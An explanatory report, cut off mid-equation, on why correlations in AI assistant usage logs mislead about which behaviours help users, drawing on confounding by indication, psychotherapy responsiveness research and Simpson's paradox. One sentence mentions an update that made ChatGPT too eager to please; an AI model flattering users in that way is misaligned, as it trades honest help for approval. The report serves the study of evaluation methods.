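# Why correlations in usage logs mislead about which AI assistant behaviours help users

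## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Companies that run AI assistants keep usage logs, which record what people asked and what the assistant replied. Analysts search these logs for behaviours that correlate with good results, hoping to learn what the assistant should do more of. These correlations can mislead them when the assistant adapts to each user. Such an assistant uses a helpful behaviour most with the users who are struggling most, and those users tend to get worse results than others whatever the assistant does. A behaviour that helps people can then look useless or even harmful in the logs.

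Suppose a tutoring assistant for school algebra gives hints only to students who are stuck. At the end of term, an analyst compares the number of hints each student received with their mark on a final test, and finds that students who got more hints did worse. The hints may have done harm by sparing students the effort of working things out. Or they may have helped, but gone to students who had been struggling from the start and would have done even worse without them. The analyst would see the same result in either case.

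Common sense does not settle which story is right. Sales and Pane (2018), in *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology*, give theoretical reasons on both sides. A hint helps a stuck student continue and can draw attention to the part of a problem that matters, but students also learn by working out things they haven't been told. There is still good reason to distrust the negative correlation, because students are most likely to ask for help when they are least likely to succeed without it. As Vanacore, Groot and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring*, this means that a plain comparison of problems tackled with and without a tutor often shows worse results with the tutor. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), a study of AI help with mathematical proofs, gives a similar warning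 about chatbot use and exam marks.

### What a log holds, and the simplest analysis of it

A chat assistant's log consists mainly of the messages, in order and usually with times. Tutoring software may store more structured data. For example, Sales and Pane used a log from Cognitive Tutor, an algebra program, that listed the problems each student worked on, with time stamps, the number of hints requested and the number of errors.

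Many services also collect signs of whether people liked what they got. In a 2025 post about an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please, OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI also pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, according to its post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). Other measures use only the messages. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a method for studying what happens after a chatbot refuses a request, checks whether the user sends another message after the assistant's first reply.

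Later results, such as an exam mark or a score on a depression questionnaire, are harder to get because they arise outside the conversation. Someone has to collect them separately and match them to users. Sales and Pane had to link the software company's log with test scores gathered by RAND, the research organisation that evaluated the program.

Given a usage log and a measure of success, the simplest analysis is to subtract the average result of conversations without the behaviour from the average result of conversations with it. If the behaviour can vary in amount, as giving hints can, the analyst instead calculates the correlation between amount and result.

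Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, give the hypothetical example of a crisis counselling service where clients' moods tend to improve after conversations with counsellors who use more positive language. A congenial client may both prompt a counsellor to be cheerful and be easier to satisfy, while cheerfulness may be out of place with a client in a difficult situation. The service might therefore be misled by the correlation into sending more clients to the cheerful counsellors. This bias makes the behaviour look more helpful than it is, whereas the bias in the algebra case makes it look less helpful. The direction depends on who tends to receive the behaviour, so an analyst cannot correct for the bias by assuming it is always the same.

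### Behaviour, outcome and need

In this report, a *behaviour* is something the assistant or a human practitioner does that an observer can count or rate, such as giving a hint, asking a question or offering reassurance. An *outcome* is a later result for the user that is used to measure help, such as solving a problem unaided or feeling less distressed. Analysts can also use ratings and return visits as outcomes, but a student may well give a thumbs-up to a hint that taught them nothing.

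*Need* is whatever in the user's state affects both how much of a behaviour the situation calls for and how well the user is likely to do. Being stuck on an equation is a need because it calls for hints and also makes a low mark more likely. A student's taste for short replies may change what the assistant writes, but it is not a need if it doesn't affect the mark. Need can change within minutes, as when a student who was lost at the start of a problem catches on halfway through.

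Usage logs rarely record directly how much help a user needs. They do contain signs of that need, and the behaviour under study is often one of them. For example, students seldom ask for hints on problems they already know how to solve, so any measure of hint use is also a measure of ability, as Sales and Pane observe. A count of hints therefore partly reflects how much difficulty the students were having.

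### History and policy

The *history* of a message is everything said in the conversation before it. An assistant's *policy* is the rule, possibly involving chance, by which it turns everything it has been given into its next message. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) uses both ideas for conversations with AI. In its notation, a policy maps a history to either a single message or a set of possible messages, each with a probability. The operator's written instructions, the model's training, and the settings that control how much chance enters its choice of words all shape the policy.

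An operator can choose a policy, but nobody directly chooses the resulting conversation, because the user writes half of it. Under the same policy, the algebra tutor may give nine hints to one student and none to another because the students differ. An analyst who compares these two conversations is therefore comparing students at least as much as amounts of help.

### What would have happened otherwise

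A student called Maya is stuck, receives a hint, and then solves the next problem alone. Whether the hint helped depends on what she would have done without it. Statisticians call her result with the hint, Y(1), and her result without it, Y(0), *potential outcomes*. Hernán and Robins (2024), in their textbook *Causal Inference*, define a causal effect for one person as a difference between these outcomes, so the hint had an effect on Maya if Y(1) and Y(0) differ.

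Only one of the two ever happens. Maya got the hint, so Y(0) is missing, and as a rule no amount of logging will supply it. Researchers therefore turn to averages over a group:

average effect = average of Y(1) if everyone got the hint − average of Y(0) if no one did

Both terms refer to the same people. The analyst's subtraction looks similar, but it compares different people. It takes the average result of those who got hints and subtracts the average result of those who did not.

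An average effect can also hide differences between individuals. Hernán and Robins invent a family of twenty Greek gods in which a heart transplant would save six, kill six and make no difference to the other eight, so its average effect is zero. Hints could easily work like that, helping students who are stuck and distracting students who were about to solve the problem on their own.

A behaviour's effect is also defined only relative to an alternative. "The effect of a hint" could mean its effect compared with the tutor staying silent, asking a question or showing the full solution. The textbook makes the same point about "the causal effect of aspirin", which is undefined without a dose, a duration and a comparison.

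Making these choices explicit defines the *estimand*, the exact causal quantity a study sets out to estimate. Kireyev's estimand is how much a refusal harms the conversations the model actually refused, "not a hypothetical average over all prompts." A single programme can have several estimands. For a programme offered to mothers of newborns, *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (Goetghebeur et al., 2019) distinguishes how much the babies would weigh at three months if every mother had been *offered* the programme from how much they would weigh if every mother had *attended* it. A tutor with a hint button raises the same choice, since a student can have the button and never press it. *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology* (Didelez, 2025) defines bias as a systematic gap between the estimand and what the analysis gives on average, so without an estimand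 it is hard even to say that an analysis is biased.

### Confounding, and how randomisation removes it

The most common source of such a gap is *confounding*, which happens when the behaviour and the outcome share a cause. In the algebra case, the shared cause is the student's need for help. Students who are stuck tend to get more hints and lower marks, so hints and low marks would be correlated even if hints had no effect.

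In medicine, this form of bias is called *confounding by indication*. It arises because the reason for giving a treatment (its "indication") also affects the outcome. Doctors give the stronger drug to sicker patients, who are already more likely to die, so a drug that saves lives can appear to do nothing or to kill. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) examine the problem in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* Psychotherapy researchers found the same problem when studying therapists who adjust to their clients, and named it *responsiveness* decades before today's AI assistants.

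Collecting more conversations reduces random error but does not remove confounding. In a larger log, the stuck students are still the ones who got the hints, so the estimate of how much the hints help becomes more precise but stays biased.

Randomisation addresses the cause of the problem by letting chance decide who gets the behaviour. Suppose that each time a student gets stuck, the tutor in effect flips a coin and gives a hint only on heads. The students who get hints and those who do not will then be alike on average in ability, mood, help at home, and everything else, including things nobody recorded. We still see only one potential outcome for each student, but chance alone now determines which one is missing. The average result in the group without hints therefore estimates how the other group would have done without them, so the analyst's subtraction, which misleads in the ordinary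 log, gives a sound estimate of the average effect. In a small experiment the groups may still differ by bad luck, but statisticians can calculate the likely size of that error, and it shrinks as the experiment grows.

This protection covers only what chance decided. Fresh and Shin imagine an experiment in which a coin flip assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same deliberately rude chatbot. The therapist soon calms the exchange, while the troll answers with an insult and the rudeness escalates. Because the chatbot was assigned at random, the experiment can measure the effect of being assigned to it. But the amount of rudeness each person met with depended on who they were, so comparing the rude conversations with the milder ones within that group reintroduces confounding.

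### Three questions that sound alike

People who ask whether hints "work" may want to know any of three things, and each calls for a different comparison.

**Does the behaviour help when the assistant uses it?** To answer this, we compare how students did when the tutor gave a hint with how the same students would have done at those moments without one. Statisticians call the mean difference the average treatment effect on the treated. Kireyev's estimand for refusals is of this kind.

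**Would more of the behaviour help?** This question is about the moments when the tutor currently gives no hint. The quantity that answers it is the effect on the untreated, which *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes as useful for planning the expansion of a programme to people it does not yet reach. If the tutor is good at spotting who is stuck, the effect of extra hints should differ from the effect of current ones, perhaps even in sign, because the current hints do a lot of good and extra hints would go mostly to students who can manage without them. An operator who correctly learns that hints help, and then instructs the model to give more of them, could make the tutor worse. "More" is also ambiguous, since it can mean hints for students who now get none, or a fourth hint for students who already get three.

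**Is one whole assistant better than another?** This question compares two policies, giving all users one assistant or giving them all the other, by how well users would fare on average under each. Companies ask it whenever they consider releasing a new model. OpenAI describes giving a candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test, an experiment that compares two versions of a product. Ordinary logs are a poor substitute for such a test when people pick their own model. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and then rates its summaries generously. The reader's taste is the confounder, and it could raise the ratings regardless of how either model behaves.

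We can know that one assistant is better than another without knowing which of its behaviours makes it better. Two tutors may differ in their hints, tone, accuracy and patience. They may also give the same number of hints but have different effects, because one gives them to students who are stuck and the other spreads them evenly. Didelez notes that a treatment in a causal study can be an adaptive rule, such as raising or lowering a dose according to the patient's progress. A rule for when to give hints is also a treatment, so a researcher can compare a tutor that waits for a third error with one that steps in after the first. This comparison is often closer to the decision a designer faces than a comparison of the total number of hints.

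## What psychotherapy researchers found, and the dispute over it

For decades, psychotherapy researchers have made the same comparison as the analyst with the algebra log. They record therapy sessions, count how often each therapist uses a technique, and check whether clients who receive more of it improve more. This association across clients is called a *process–outcome correlation*, and it has been close to zero for many techniques that therapists consider essential.

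One example is the interpretation, a therapist's suggestion about the meaning behind something the client says, feels or does. *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy* (Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko, 1998) lists interpretations among the techniques with no consistent statistical link to good outcomes, along with therapists' disclosures about themselves and attention to the client's self-image. Therapists' level of training and years of experience did not consistently predict outcomes either.

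These results often surprised the researchers. In 1986, Piper and colleagues expected patients to benefit from interpretations about important people in their lives, especially interpretations that linked the patient's parents with the therapist. As Stiles and colleagues recount, most of the correlations were not statistically significant, there were no more significant ones than chance would produce, and many of those associated the interpretations with patients getting worse. In 1981, Hill and colleagues did not find the benefit they expected from therapists' smiles and nods. They later suggested that a nod at the right moment might matter more than the number of nods.

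### How small the correlations are

More recent studies mostly rate sessions instead of counting single techniques. *Adherence* is how closely the therapist follows the treatment model, and *competence* is how skilfully the therapist does so. Trained raters usually score both from recordings.

Four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have averaged the correlations between these ratings and clients' outcomes. *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) covered therapy for adults. Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues (2014) covered only cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence and outcome* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) covered younger clients. The largest is *Associations between treatment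 adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (2022), by Power, Noble and colleagues. They found 62 suitable studies and also report the earlier averages.

| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Adherence and outcome | Competence and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 36 studies of adults | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues | 7 studies of CBT | not significant | 0.24 |
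| Collyer and colleagues | 29 samples of children and adolescents | 0.10 | not significant |
| Power and colleagues, ordinary analyses | 28 studies of adherence, 27 of competence | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.17 |
| Power and colleagues, analyses that allow for differences between therapists | 7 studies of each | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.17 means that competence ratings account for about 3% of the variation in clients' outcomes. The last row matters because some therapists get better results than others for reasons unrelated to the technique under study, such as warmth. In an ordinary analysis, those better results can look like effects of the technique. But the competence figure of 0.03 is based on only 517 clients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21. That range includes 0.17, so the apparent drop from 0.17 to 0.03 may be due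 to chance.

### The drug metaphor

Well before these meta-analyses appeared, *Disabuse of the Drug Metaphor* (Stiles and Shapiro, 1994) challenged the reasoning that would take such results to mean that the techniques do little. Stiles and Shapiro argued that researchers were treating a technique like the active ingredient of a drug. On this view, if interpretation is an active ingredient of a successful therapy, clients who receive a higher dose of it should improve more, and if dose and improvement do not correlate across clients, interpretation has no effect.

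Stiles and Shapiro tested the drug metaphor's prediction on 39 clients, most of them depressed, who had received brief therapy. They measured five kinds of talk that were relevant in theory, and compared the amount of each with how fast the clients improved on three standard symptom measures. They did not find the predicted correlations.

The reasoning has still lasted. *Treatment adherence*, a study of flexibility in therapists, quotes a version that Imel and Wampold published in 2008. In their version, if a specific ingredient is critical to a treatment's success, then how closely the therapist follows the protocol should be related to the outcome.

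Even for drugs, this works only if the dose doesn't depend on the patient's condition. In a trial, the experimenter sets the dose, but in ordinary practice doctors adjust it to how the patient is doing, which introduces confounding by indication. Therapists can adjust what they give far more freely than doctors can, even from one sentence to the next.

### Ballistic and responsive action

Stiles and colleagues based their 1998 argument on that freedom. They distinguish *ballistic* action, which is fixed at the start and carries on whatever happens, from *responsive* action, which changes with the emerging context, including what the other person says and does. No real therapy is ballistic, but researchers reason as if it were when they treat the number of a therapist's interpretations as a dose.

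Responsiveness occurs on every time scale. A clinic may choose a treatment to suit a client's diagnosis, and a therapist may change strategy after a month or soften an interpretation halfway through saying it. Stiles and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a transcript of a session with Rhoda, a student with anorexia, who was complaining that her mother had gone away and left her to run the house. The therapist suggested that her mother was overreacting to Rhoda's claims of independence, much as Rhoda had overreacted to her family's remarks about how much she ate. Rhoda fell silent, then moved the conversation away from food. After some fumbling, the therapist dropped the comparison and agreed, in effect, that nobody should have to keep house and go to college at the same time. Rhoda's reaction helped determine how much interpretation she received, so a count of interpretations in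 that session partly reflects her behaviour.

Responsiveness can be hostile, as when a lawyer cross-examining a witness responds to many of the same cues as a therapist. Stiles and colleagues therefore reserve the term *appropriate responsiveness* for doing what the goal of the treatment requires, which may differ from what the client wants at that moment. They cite a therapist who ended a stalemate by sharply telling an adolescent to take his dirty shoes off the couch. The boy's father had been overly permissive, so the boy may have needed firmness.

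### Why a useful technique may not predict improvement

The argument against the drug metaphor starts from the fact that clients need different amounts of a technique. A therapist who responds appropriately gives each client roughly the right amount, so clients who receive more of it do about as well as clients who receive less. The correlation between amount and outcome is then close to zero because therapists are using the technique well. Stiles and colleagues stress that responsiveness removes the correlation rather than merely obscuring it with random noise.

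Their main example is a cognitive therapist treating depression, who spends part of each session on the client's negative self-image. This focus may be crucial, but some clients need a lot of it and others need little. If most clients get as much as they need, the amount will not predict who improves.

Stiles and colleagues add that the correlation vanishes only if how much a client needs is unrelated to how well that client is likely to do. Suppose a negative self-image is especially hard to treat. Therapists rightly give it the most attention in the clients who have the worst self-image, but those clients still finish worse than clients who needed none. The focus then correlates negatively with the outcome, even though it helped every client who received it. Kramer and Stiles (2015), in *The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy*, describe a similar problem with interpretations. Clients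 with little capacity for insight may need to hear an interpretation repeated and rephrased several times, and may improve less than insightful clients who grasp it at once.

These are two different mechanisms. In the first, every client gets enough, so the amount makes no visible difference. In the second, the severity of the client's problem is a need that confounds the correlation, as being stuck did for the algebra hints. The first mechanism requires therapists to judge each client's requirements well and to have the time and skill to meet them, while the second requires only that therapists tend to do more for clients who are worse off. The next section uses algebra to separate the two.

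"Important" has two meanings in this argument. A technique is clinically important if the outcome depends on the therapist using it properly. It is statistically important if clients who get more of it do better. A technique can be clinically important without being statistically important. A positive correlation can also mislead. For instance, cognitive therapists may underestimate how much a genuine relationship with the client matters. If so, many of their clients get too little of it, and those who get more do better. According to Stiles and colleagues, the size of such a correlation reflects the size of the shortfall, not the importance of the technique.

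They use the same idea to explain why very different therapies tend to have similar results, a long-standing puzzle in the field. If therapists of every school adapt their methods to each client, the schools may end up about equally effective even though they share few techniques.

### Evidence that therapists adjust

Several studies confirm that what therapists do depends on the client. Hardy and colleagues (1998) examined two manual-based therapies for depression. Stiles and colleagues report that when clients tended to get overinvolved with other people, therapists in both treatments used more techniques centred on feelings and relationships. Therapists in the cognitive-behavioural therapy also used more cognitive and behavioural techniques with clients who tended to keep their distance. The two kinds of client did about equally well in each treatment.

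Stiles and colleagues suggest that outcomes were equal because the therapists adapted, but outcomes would also have been equal if the mix of techniques made no difference. Hardy and colleagues established that therapists adapt, which the argument requires, but they did not establish that adapting helped.

Kramer and Stiles review further studies of this kind. Connolly Gibbons and colleagues found that therapists gave more clarifications to clients with more severe depression, a pattern most likely to make a technique look harmful. Flückiger and Znoj found that therapists countered clients' anxious or depressed moods non-verbally, minute by minute, and that sessions where they did this tended to be of better quality. Goates-Jones, however, looked at whether therapists responded differently when clients told their stories with more attention to their inner experience, and found no effect.

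Despland and colleagues found that psychodynamic therapists gave more interpretations to clients with mature defence mechanisms (healthier ways of managing painful feelings) and more support to clients with immature ones. If clients with mature defences also have better prospects, this pattern makes interpretations look more helpful than they are. The bias runs the other way in Kramer and Stiles's own example, where therapists give the interpretations to clients with little insight. Anderson and colleagues found relatively many interpretations in subtly hostile exchanges, which may also make interpretations look less helpful than they are. A researcher who knows only that therapists are responsive therefore cannot tell whether the correlation overstates or understates how much interpretations help.

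### Clients who leave when they are well enough

The number of sessions is the easiest part of therapy to count, and research on it shows responsiveness most clearly. Earlier researchers had plotted dose–effect curves, in which the share of clients who have improved rises quickly over the first sessions and then levels off. Researchers usually took this to mean that each further session adds less benefit.

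Baldwin, Berkeljon and colleagues (2009) point out in *Rates of Change in Naturalistic Psychotherapy* that such curves combine clients whose treatments differed in total length, on the implicit assumption that they all improve at the same rate. In the rival *good-enough level* model, clients improve at different speeds, and treatment tends to end when the client and therapist agree, openly or tacitly, that the client is well enough.

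Suppose that every client stops therapy after gaining 12 points on a wellbeing scale. Half of them gain 3 points a session and leave after 4 sessions, while the other half gain 1 point a session and leave after 12. Every session helps, yet clients who have 12 sessions gain no more in total than clients who have 4. Each client also improves at a steady rate, but the average gain falls from 2 points a session to 1 after the fourth session. This looks like diminishing returns, but it happens because the faster clients have left.

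Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006), in *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, studied 1,868 clients in British primary care who attended between 1 and 12 therapy sessions, ended treatment by agreement, and filled in a questionnaire on psychological distress at the beginning and end. Of these, 1,472 had started with scores in the clinical range. To count as recovered, a client had to move out of that range by more than measurement error could explain. Among clients who attended one session, 88% recovered, compared with 62% of those who attended twelve.

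The correlation between number of sessions and recovery rate was −0.91. It is so strong because it was calculated from the recovery rates of groups of clients, and averaging within groups removes most of the differences between individuals. The correlation across individual clients must be far weaker, since most people recovered however long their treatment lasted. Even so, a manager who assumed that fewer sessions caused the higher recovery rates would cut every treatment to a single session.

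Stiles, Barkham and Wheeler found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Duration of psychological therapy*, which analysed the records of 26,430 patients treated over 12 years at 50 British services, including university counselling centres, workplace schemes and charities. The patients attended 8.3 sessions on average. In most settings the length of therapy had little relation to recovery, and where the two were related, shorter treatments tended to go with more recovery. *The effect of length, duration, and intensity of psychological therapy on CORE global distress scores* also reports no link between the number of sessions and improvement. In that study, patients who began more distressed had longer therapy, so need affected the amount of treatment, as the responsiveness argument supposes.

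Like the theory they support, these studies leave out clients who quit early because they were disappointed. Barkham and colleagues included only clients whose treatment had a planned ending, and a client who agrees to stop after one session has usually improved already. This selection raises the recovery rate for short treatments, so it may explain part of the steep decline. The studies also don't show that treatment length is irrelevant. A later review found that people's rates of change varied as the good-enough level model predicts, but that most people still responded within the range of sessions that dose–effect studies had described.

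Comparing services instead of clients can reverse the result. Among 19,395 patients in English services, recovery rates were higher at services that provided more sessions on average. A service's average depends partly on its budget and rules, so it depends less on how fast any one client improves. Services with more generous limits may also differ in other ways. Fixing the number of sessions in advance prevents clients' progress from affecting how long treatment lasts. Barkham, Rees and colleagues did this in *Dose-effect relations in time-limited psychotherapy for depression*, randomly assigning 212 depressed clients to 8 or 16 sessions. They used the data to study the shape of the dose–effect curve and whether acute problems respond sooner than chronic ones.

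### Objections to the measures and the statistics

Stiles and Shapiro's 1994 article drew two immediate replies, both blaming the method. Silberschatz thought researchers needed more complex measures. He had some evidence from single-case studies, in which he and his colleagues rated whether a therapist's response contradicted a frightening belief the client held. These ratings predicted how engaged the client was in the next few moments. But unlike someone counting interpretations, the rater has already considered what that particular client needed.

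In *Recipes for Psychotherapy*, Sechrest (1994) criticized Stiles and Shapiro's analysis for not using multivariate methods, which examine several variables together, and for not making full use of the data on each client's progress over time. Sechrest also argued that they had paid too little attention to statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Giving up the search for effective ingredients, Sechrest warned, would harm both research and practice.

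Stiles (1994) replied in *Drugs, Recipes, Babies, Bathwater, and Psychotherapy Process Outcome Relations* that he had tried the multivariate approach and that it did no better. He thought the problem was how researchers interpret correlations, including positive ones, and that better measures or analyses would not fix it.

That reply does not answer the objection about statistical power. With 39 clients, a correlation must be about 0.32 or larger to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.25, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in three, and a more elaborate analysis of the same 39 people would not raise that chance much.

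A true correlation of 0.25 would not mean the treatment was weak, either. Researchers later simulated data under conditions likely to be common in psychotherapy studies and found that even an excellent measure of therapy quality would correlate only about 0.25 with outcome. Under conditions chosen to favour a strong relationship, the correlation rose only to between 0.38 and 0.51. These correlations are small partly because some clients would recover with any therapist and others with none, so therapy quality decides the outcome for only a limited group.

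A study needs about 120 clients to have a four in five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, and the studies in Power and colleagues' meta-analysis averaged 90. Pooling the studies largely solves this problem. The pooled confidence interval for competence, 0.07 to 0.26, just includes 0.25, so competence could matter a good deal. The interval for adherence, −0.03 to 0.16, excludes 0.25. Low power can therefore explain why Stiles and Shapiro found nothing, but not why adherence predicts so little across 2,015 clients.

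### Do positive correlations refute the argument?

Hayes, Castonguay and Goldfried (1996), in *The Study of Change in Psychotherapy*, accepted that researchers can misread correlations but denied that the method had failed. They argued that Stiles and Shapiro had not tested it fairly, because neither theory nor earlier research gave strong reason to expect that the kinds of talk the two had chosen would predict outcome. Hayes and colleagues described research programmes that started from better-grounded variables, found positive correlations, and used them alongside other methods to improve treatment.

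In *When More of a Good Thing Is Better*, Stiles (1996) replied that more of a good thing helps when clients are not getting enough of it, perhaps because their therapists lack the time to provide it or do not know that it matters. He added that many of the examples were not techniques. Some were changes in the client's own thinking and feeling, which are hard to achieve and are steps towards recovery, so clients who manage more of them naturally do better. Others were judgements of how well the therapy was going. He argued that his critics had concentrated on the relatively rare positive results and passed over the more common null ones.

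The reply's distinction between what a therapist does and what a client achieves is useful, because a therapist can decide to give more interpretations but cannot decide that the client will have more insight. The rest of the reply, however, can explain any correlation, so the correlations don't support it. Stiles can attribute a positive correlation to a shortage of a technique, a null one to therapists giving every client what they need, and a negative one to clients with severe problems receiving more of it.

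The responsiveness explanation can be tested if researchers measure clients' requirements separately. They can then check whether the amount of a technique follows those requirements, and whether positive correlations appear among therapists who adjust poorly. Few researchers have tried this. Kramer and Stiles examined 178 works that cited the 1998 article and judged that 120 merely acknowledged the problem, for example to explain a disappointing result, without proposing a way to deal with it. *The assessment of therapist responsiveness in psychotherapy research* (Esposito, Cuomo and colleagues, 2024) found only 11 studies that had measured responsiveness, with no agreed definition or instrument. All five that related responsiveness to clients' outcomes found a positive association. But most of the instruments rate how well the therapist responds overall, so they do not show whether the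 amount of a particular technique followed the client's need for it.

### Weak techniques, noisy measures or responsiveness

A useless technique would also have a correlation near zero. Webb and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation of their results, that adherence and competence may do little to change symptoms in the therapies they reviewed. The responsiveness argument shows that a null correlation is no evidence against a technique, but it cannot rule out this explanation. A therapist could use the argument to defend a worthless technique as easily as a valuable one used well.

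The spread of results gives some reason to doubt that techniques are weak in every setting. If the true correlation were close to zero everywhere, studies would differ mainly by chance. In Power and colleagues' ordinary analyses, chance accounts for less than a third of the variation between studies, for both adherence and competence. Webb and colleagues also found large differences between studies, so they urged caution about their averages. The variation beyond chance could come from differences between settings in how therapists adjust, but it could also come from differences in how well the techniques work or how well researchers measure them.

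Measurement error shrinks correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the behaviour measure × reliability of the outcome measure)

Reliability runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for a perfect measure. To reduce a true correlation of 0.25 to the 0.06 that Power and colleagues found for adherence, both measures would need a very poor reliability of about 0.24. But the average correlation they estimated could be as high as 0.16, the top of their confidence interval, and a reliability of 0.64 in both measures would be enough to reduce 0.25 to that. Adherence scores could plausibly be that noisy, since raters heard on average only about a third of each client's sessions. Many of the studies also came from trials that trained and supervised therapists to a common standard. This leaves little variation in adherence to correlate with outcomes, and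 Power and colleagues think the correlations may be stronger in routine care.

Responsiveness can turn a positive correlation into a negative one, but random error of this kind cannot. Power and colleagues found negative average correlations between competence and outcome in treatments for addiction and in emotion-focused therapy. Skill seems unlikely to harm these clients. Therapists may have had to work hardest with those who were doing worst, but averages for small groups of studies can also fall below zero by chance.

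Clients can also push competence ratings in the other direction. Most raters judge sessions with real patients, and *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (2024) cautions that the patient may influence the therapist behaviour being rated. A cooperative client gives the therapist more chances to look skilful and may also be more likely to recover, which would make competence appear to matter more than it does. Some researchers therefore recommend rating therapists in role-plays with a standardised patient, so that easy clients can't raise a therapist's score.

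## How adjusting to need erases or reverses a correlation

The responsiveness argument has two mechanisms, confounding by need and giving everyone roughly the right amount, which simple arithmetic can separate. Either can produce a zero correlation for a behaviour that helps everyone, but under different conditions.

### A table of 1,000 users

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 users each bring a problem to an assistant, and half of the problems are easy and half are hard. Users with easy problems succeed 70% of the time without guidance and 90% of the time with it. Users with hard problems succeed 30% of the time without guidance and 50% of the time with it. Guidance therefore raises the success rate by 20 percentage points in both groups.

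The assistant is good at spotting hard problems, so it guides 90% of the hard cases and only 10% of the easy ones.

| | Guided users | Successes | Unguided users | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 450 | 225 (50%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Easy problems | 50 | 45 (90%) | 450 | 315 (70%) |
| All problems | 500 | 270 (54%) | 500 | 330 (66%) |

If the log doesn't record difficulty, the analyst sees only the bottom row, where guidance seems to lower success by 12 points. Most guided users had hard problems and most unguided users had easy ones, so the comparison is largely between hard and easy problems.

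Changing who gets the guidance changes the result, even though the guidance itself works equally well throughout:

| Hard cases guided | Easy cases guided | Success with guidance | Success without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 54% | 66% | −12 points |
| 75% | 25% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 50% | +20 points |
| 25% | 75% | 80% | 40% | +40 points |
| 10% | 90% | 86% | 34% | +52 points |

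Only the middle row gives the true effect. All five rows follow from one formula:

difference in the log = true effect − (easy cases' advantage) × (share of hard cases among guided users − their share among unguided users)

Easy cases have a 40-point advantage with or without guidance. In the first row, hard cases make up 90% of guided users and 10% of unguided users, so the difference is 20 − 40 × 0.8 = −12. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives a general version for regression, in which the bias again depends on how unevenly the confounder is spread between the two groups.

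Under this formula, the sign can flip only if the easy cases' advantage is larger than the effect of guidance, because the difference between the two shares cannot exceed 1. If easy cases had an advantage of only 15 points, guidance would look helpful no matter which cases the assistant gave it to.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this pattern *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association between two variables appears, disappears or reverses when the population is divided into subgroups. The name comes from a 1951 paper by Simpson, though Pearson and Yule had described it around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces Simpson's original numbers, which resemble the row with a difference of zero. Half of the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups, but treated patients do better among both men (61% against 57%) and women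 (44% against 40%). Women recover less often in this example, and they make up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

*Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) retells a real comparison of open surgery for kidney stones with percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which reaches the stone through a small puncture in the skin. Open surgery succeeded more often with small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and with large or multiple stones (73.0% against 68.8%), but less often over all patients (78.0% against 82.6%). Stone size explains the reversal, since about 77% of the patients with large or multiple stones had open surgery, while about 76% of those with small stones had the puncture method. The patients may have differed in other ways too, so even the figures for each stone size could be biased.

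*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* uses the same data to illustrate Cornfield's inequality, under which a third variable can reverse an association only if its own association with the outcome is larger than the original one. Small stones had a success rate 16 points higher than large ones, while the two treatments differed by only 5 points overall, so stone size was strong enough to reverse the association. An analyst who finds that guided users do 12 points worse can apply the same test. To reverse that finding, some difference among the users would have to separate their success rates by more than 12 points. In the table of 1,000 users, difficulty separates them by 24 points, since 72% of easy cases succeed and 48% of hard ones do.

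Dividing users into subgroups does not always give a better answer. Difficulty is a confounder, present before the assistant decides whether to give guidance. Suppose the analyst instead divides users by whether they understood the method at the end of the conversation. If guidance works by producing that understanding, comparing only users who understood would hide the benefit. Understanding would then be a *mediator*, a variable on the path from cause to effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that analysts cannot distinguish a mediator from a confounder by statistics alone, because either could have produced the same data. To tell them apart, the analyst has to know how the variables came about.

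The reversal also disappears when we compare guiding all 1,000 users with guiding none, because guidance would raise the share who succeed from 50% to 70%. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causation, proved that an action that raises the chance of success in every subgroup must raise it in the whole population, as long as the action doesn't change how people are distributed among the subgroups. In Pearl's view, the paradox seems strange because people read "guided users succeed less often" as "guiding users makes them succeed less often".

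Reversals may be rare in general. In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, they appeared in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables. But this figure is weak evidence of how common reversals are in usage logs, because an assistant that responds to difficulty does not give guidance at random.

### When the behaviour comes in amounts

Guidance in the table is all or nothing, but a tutor can give any number of hints. Let B be the amount of a behaviour a user receives, N the user's need and Y the outcome, and suppose that

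Y = bB − gN + noise

B = aN + e

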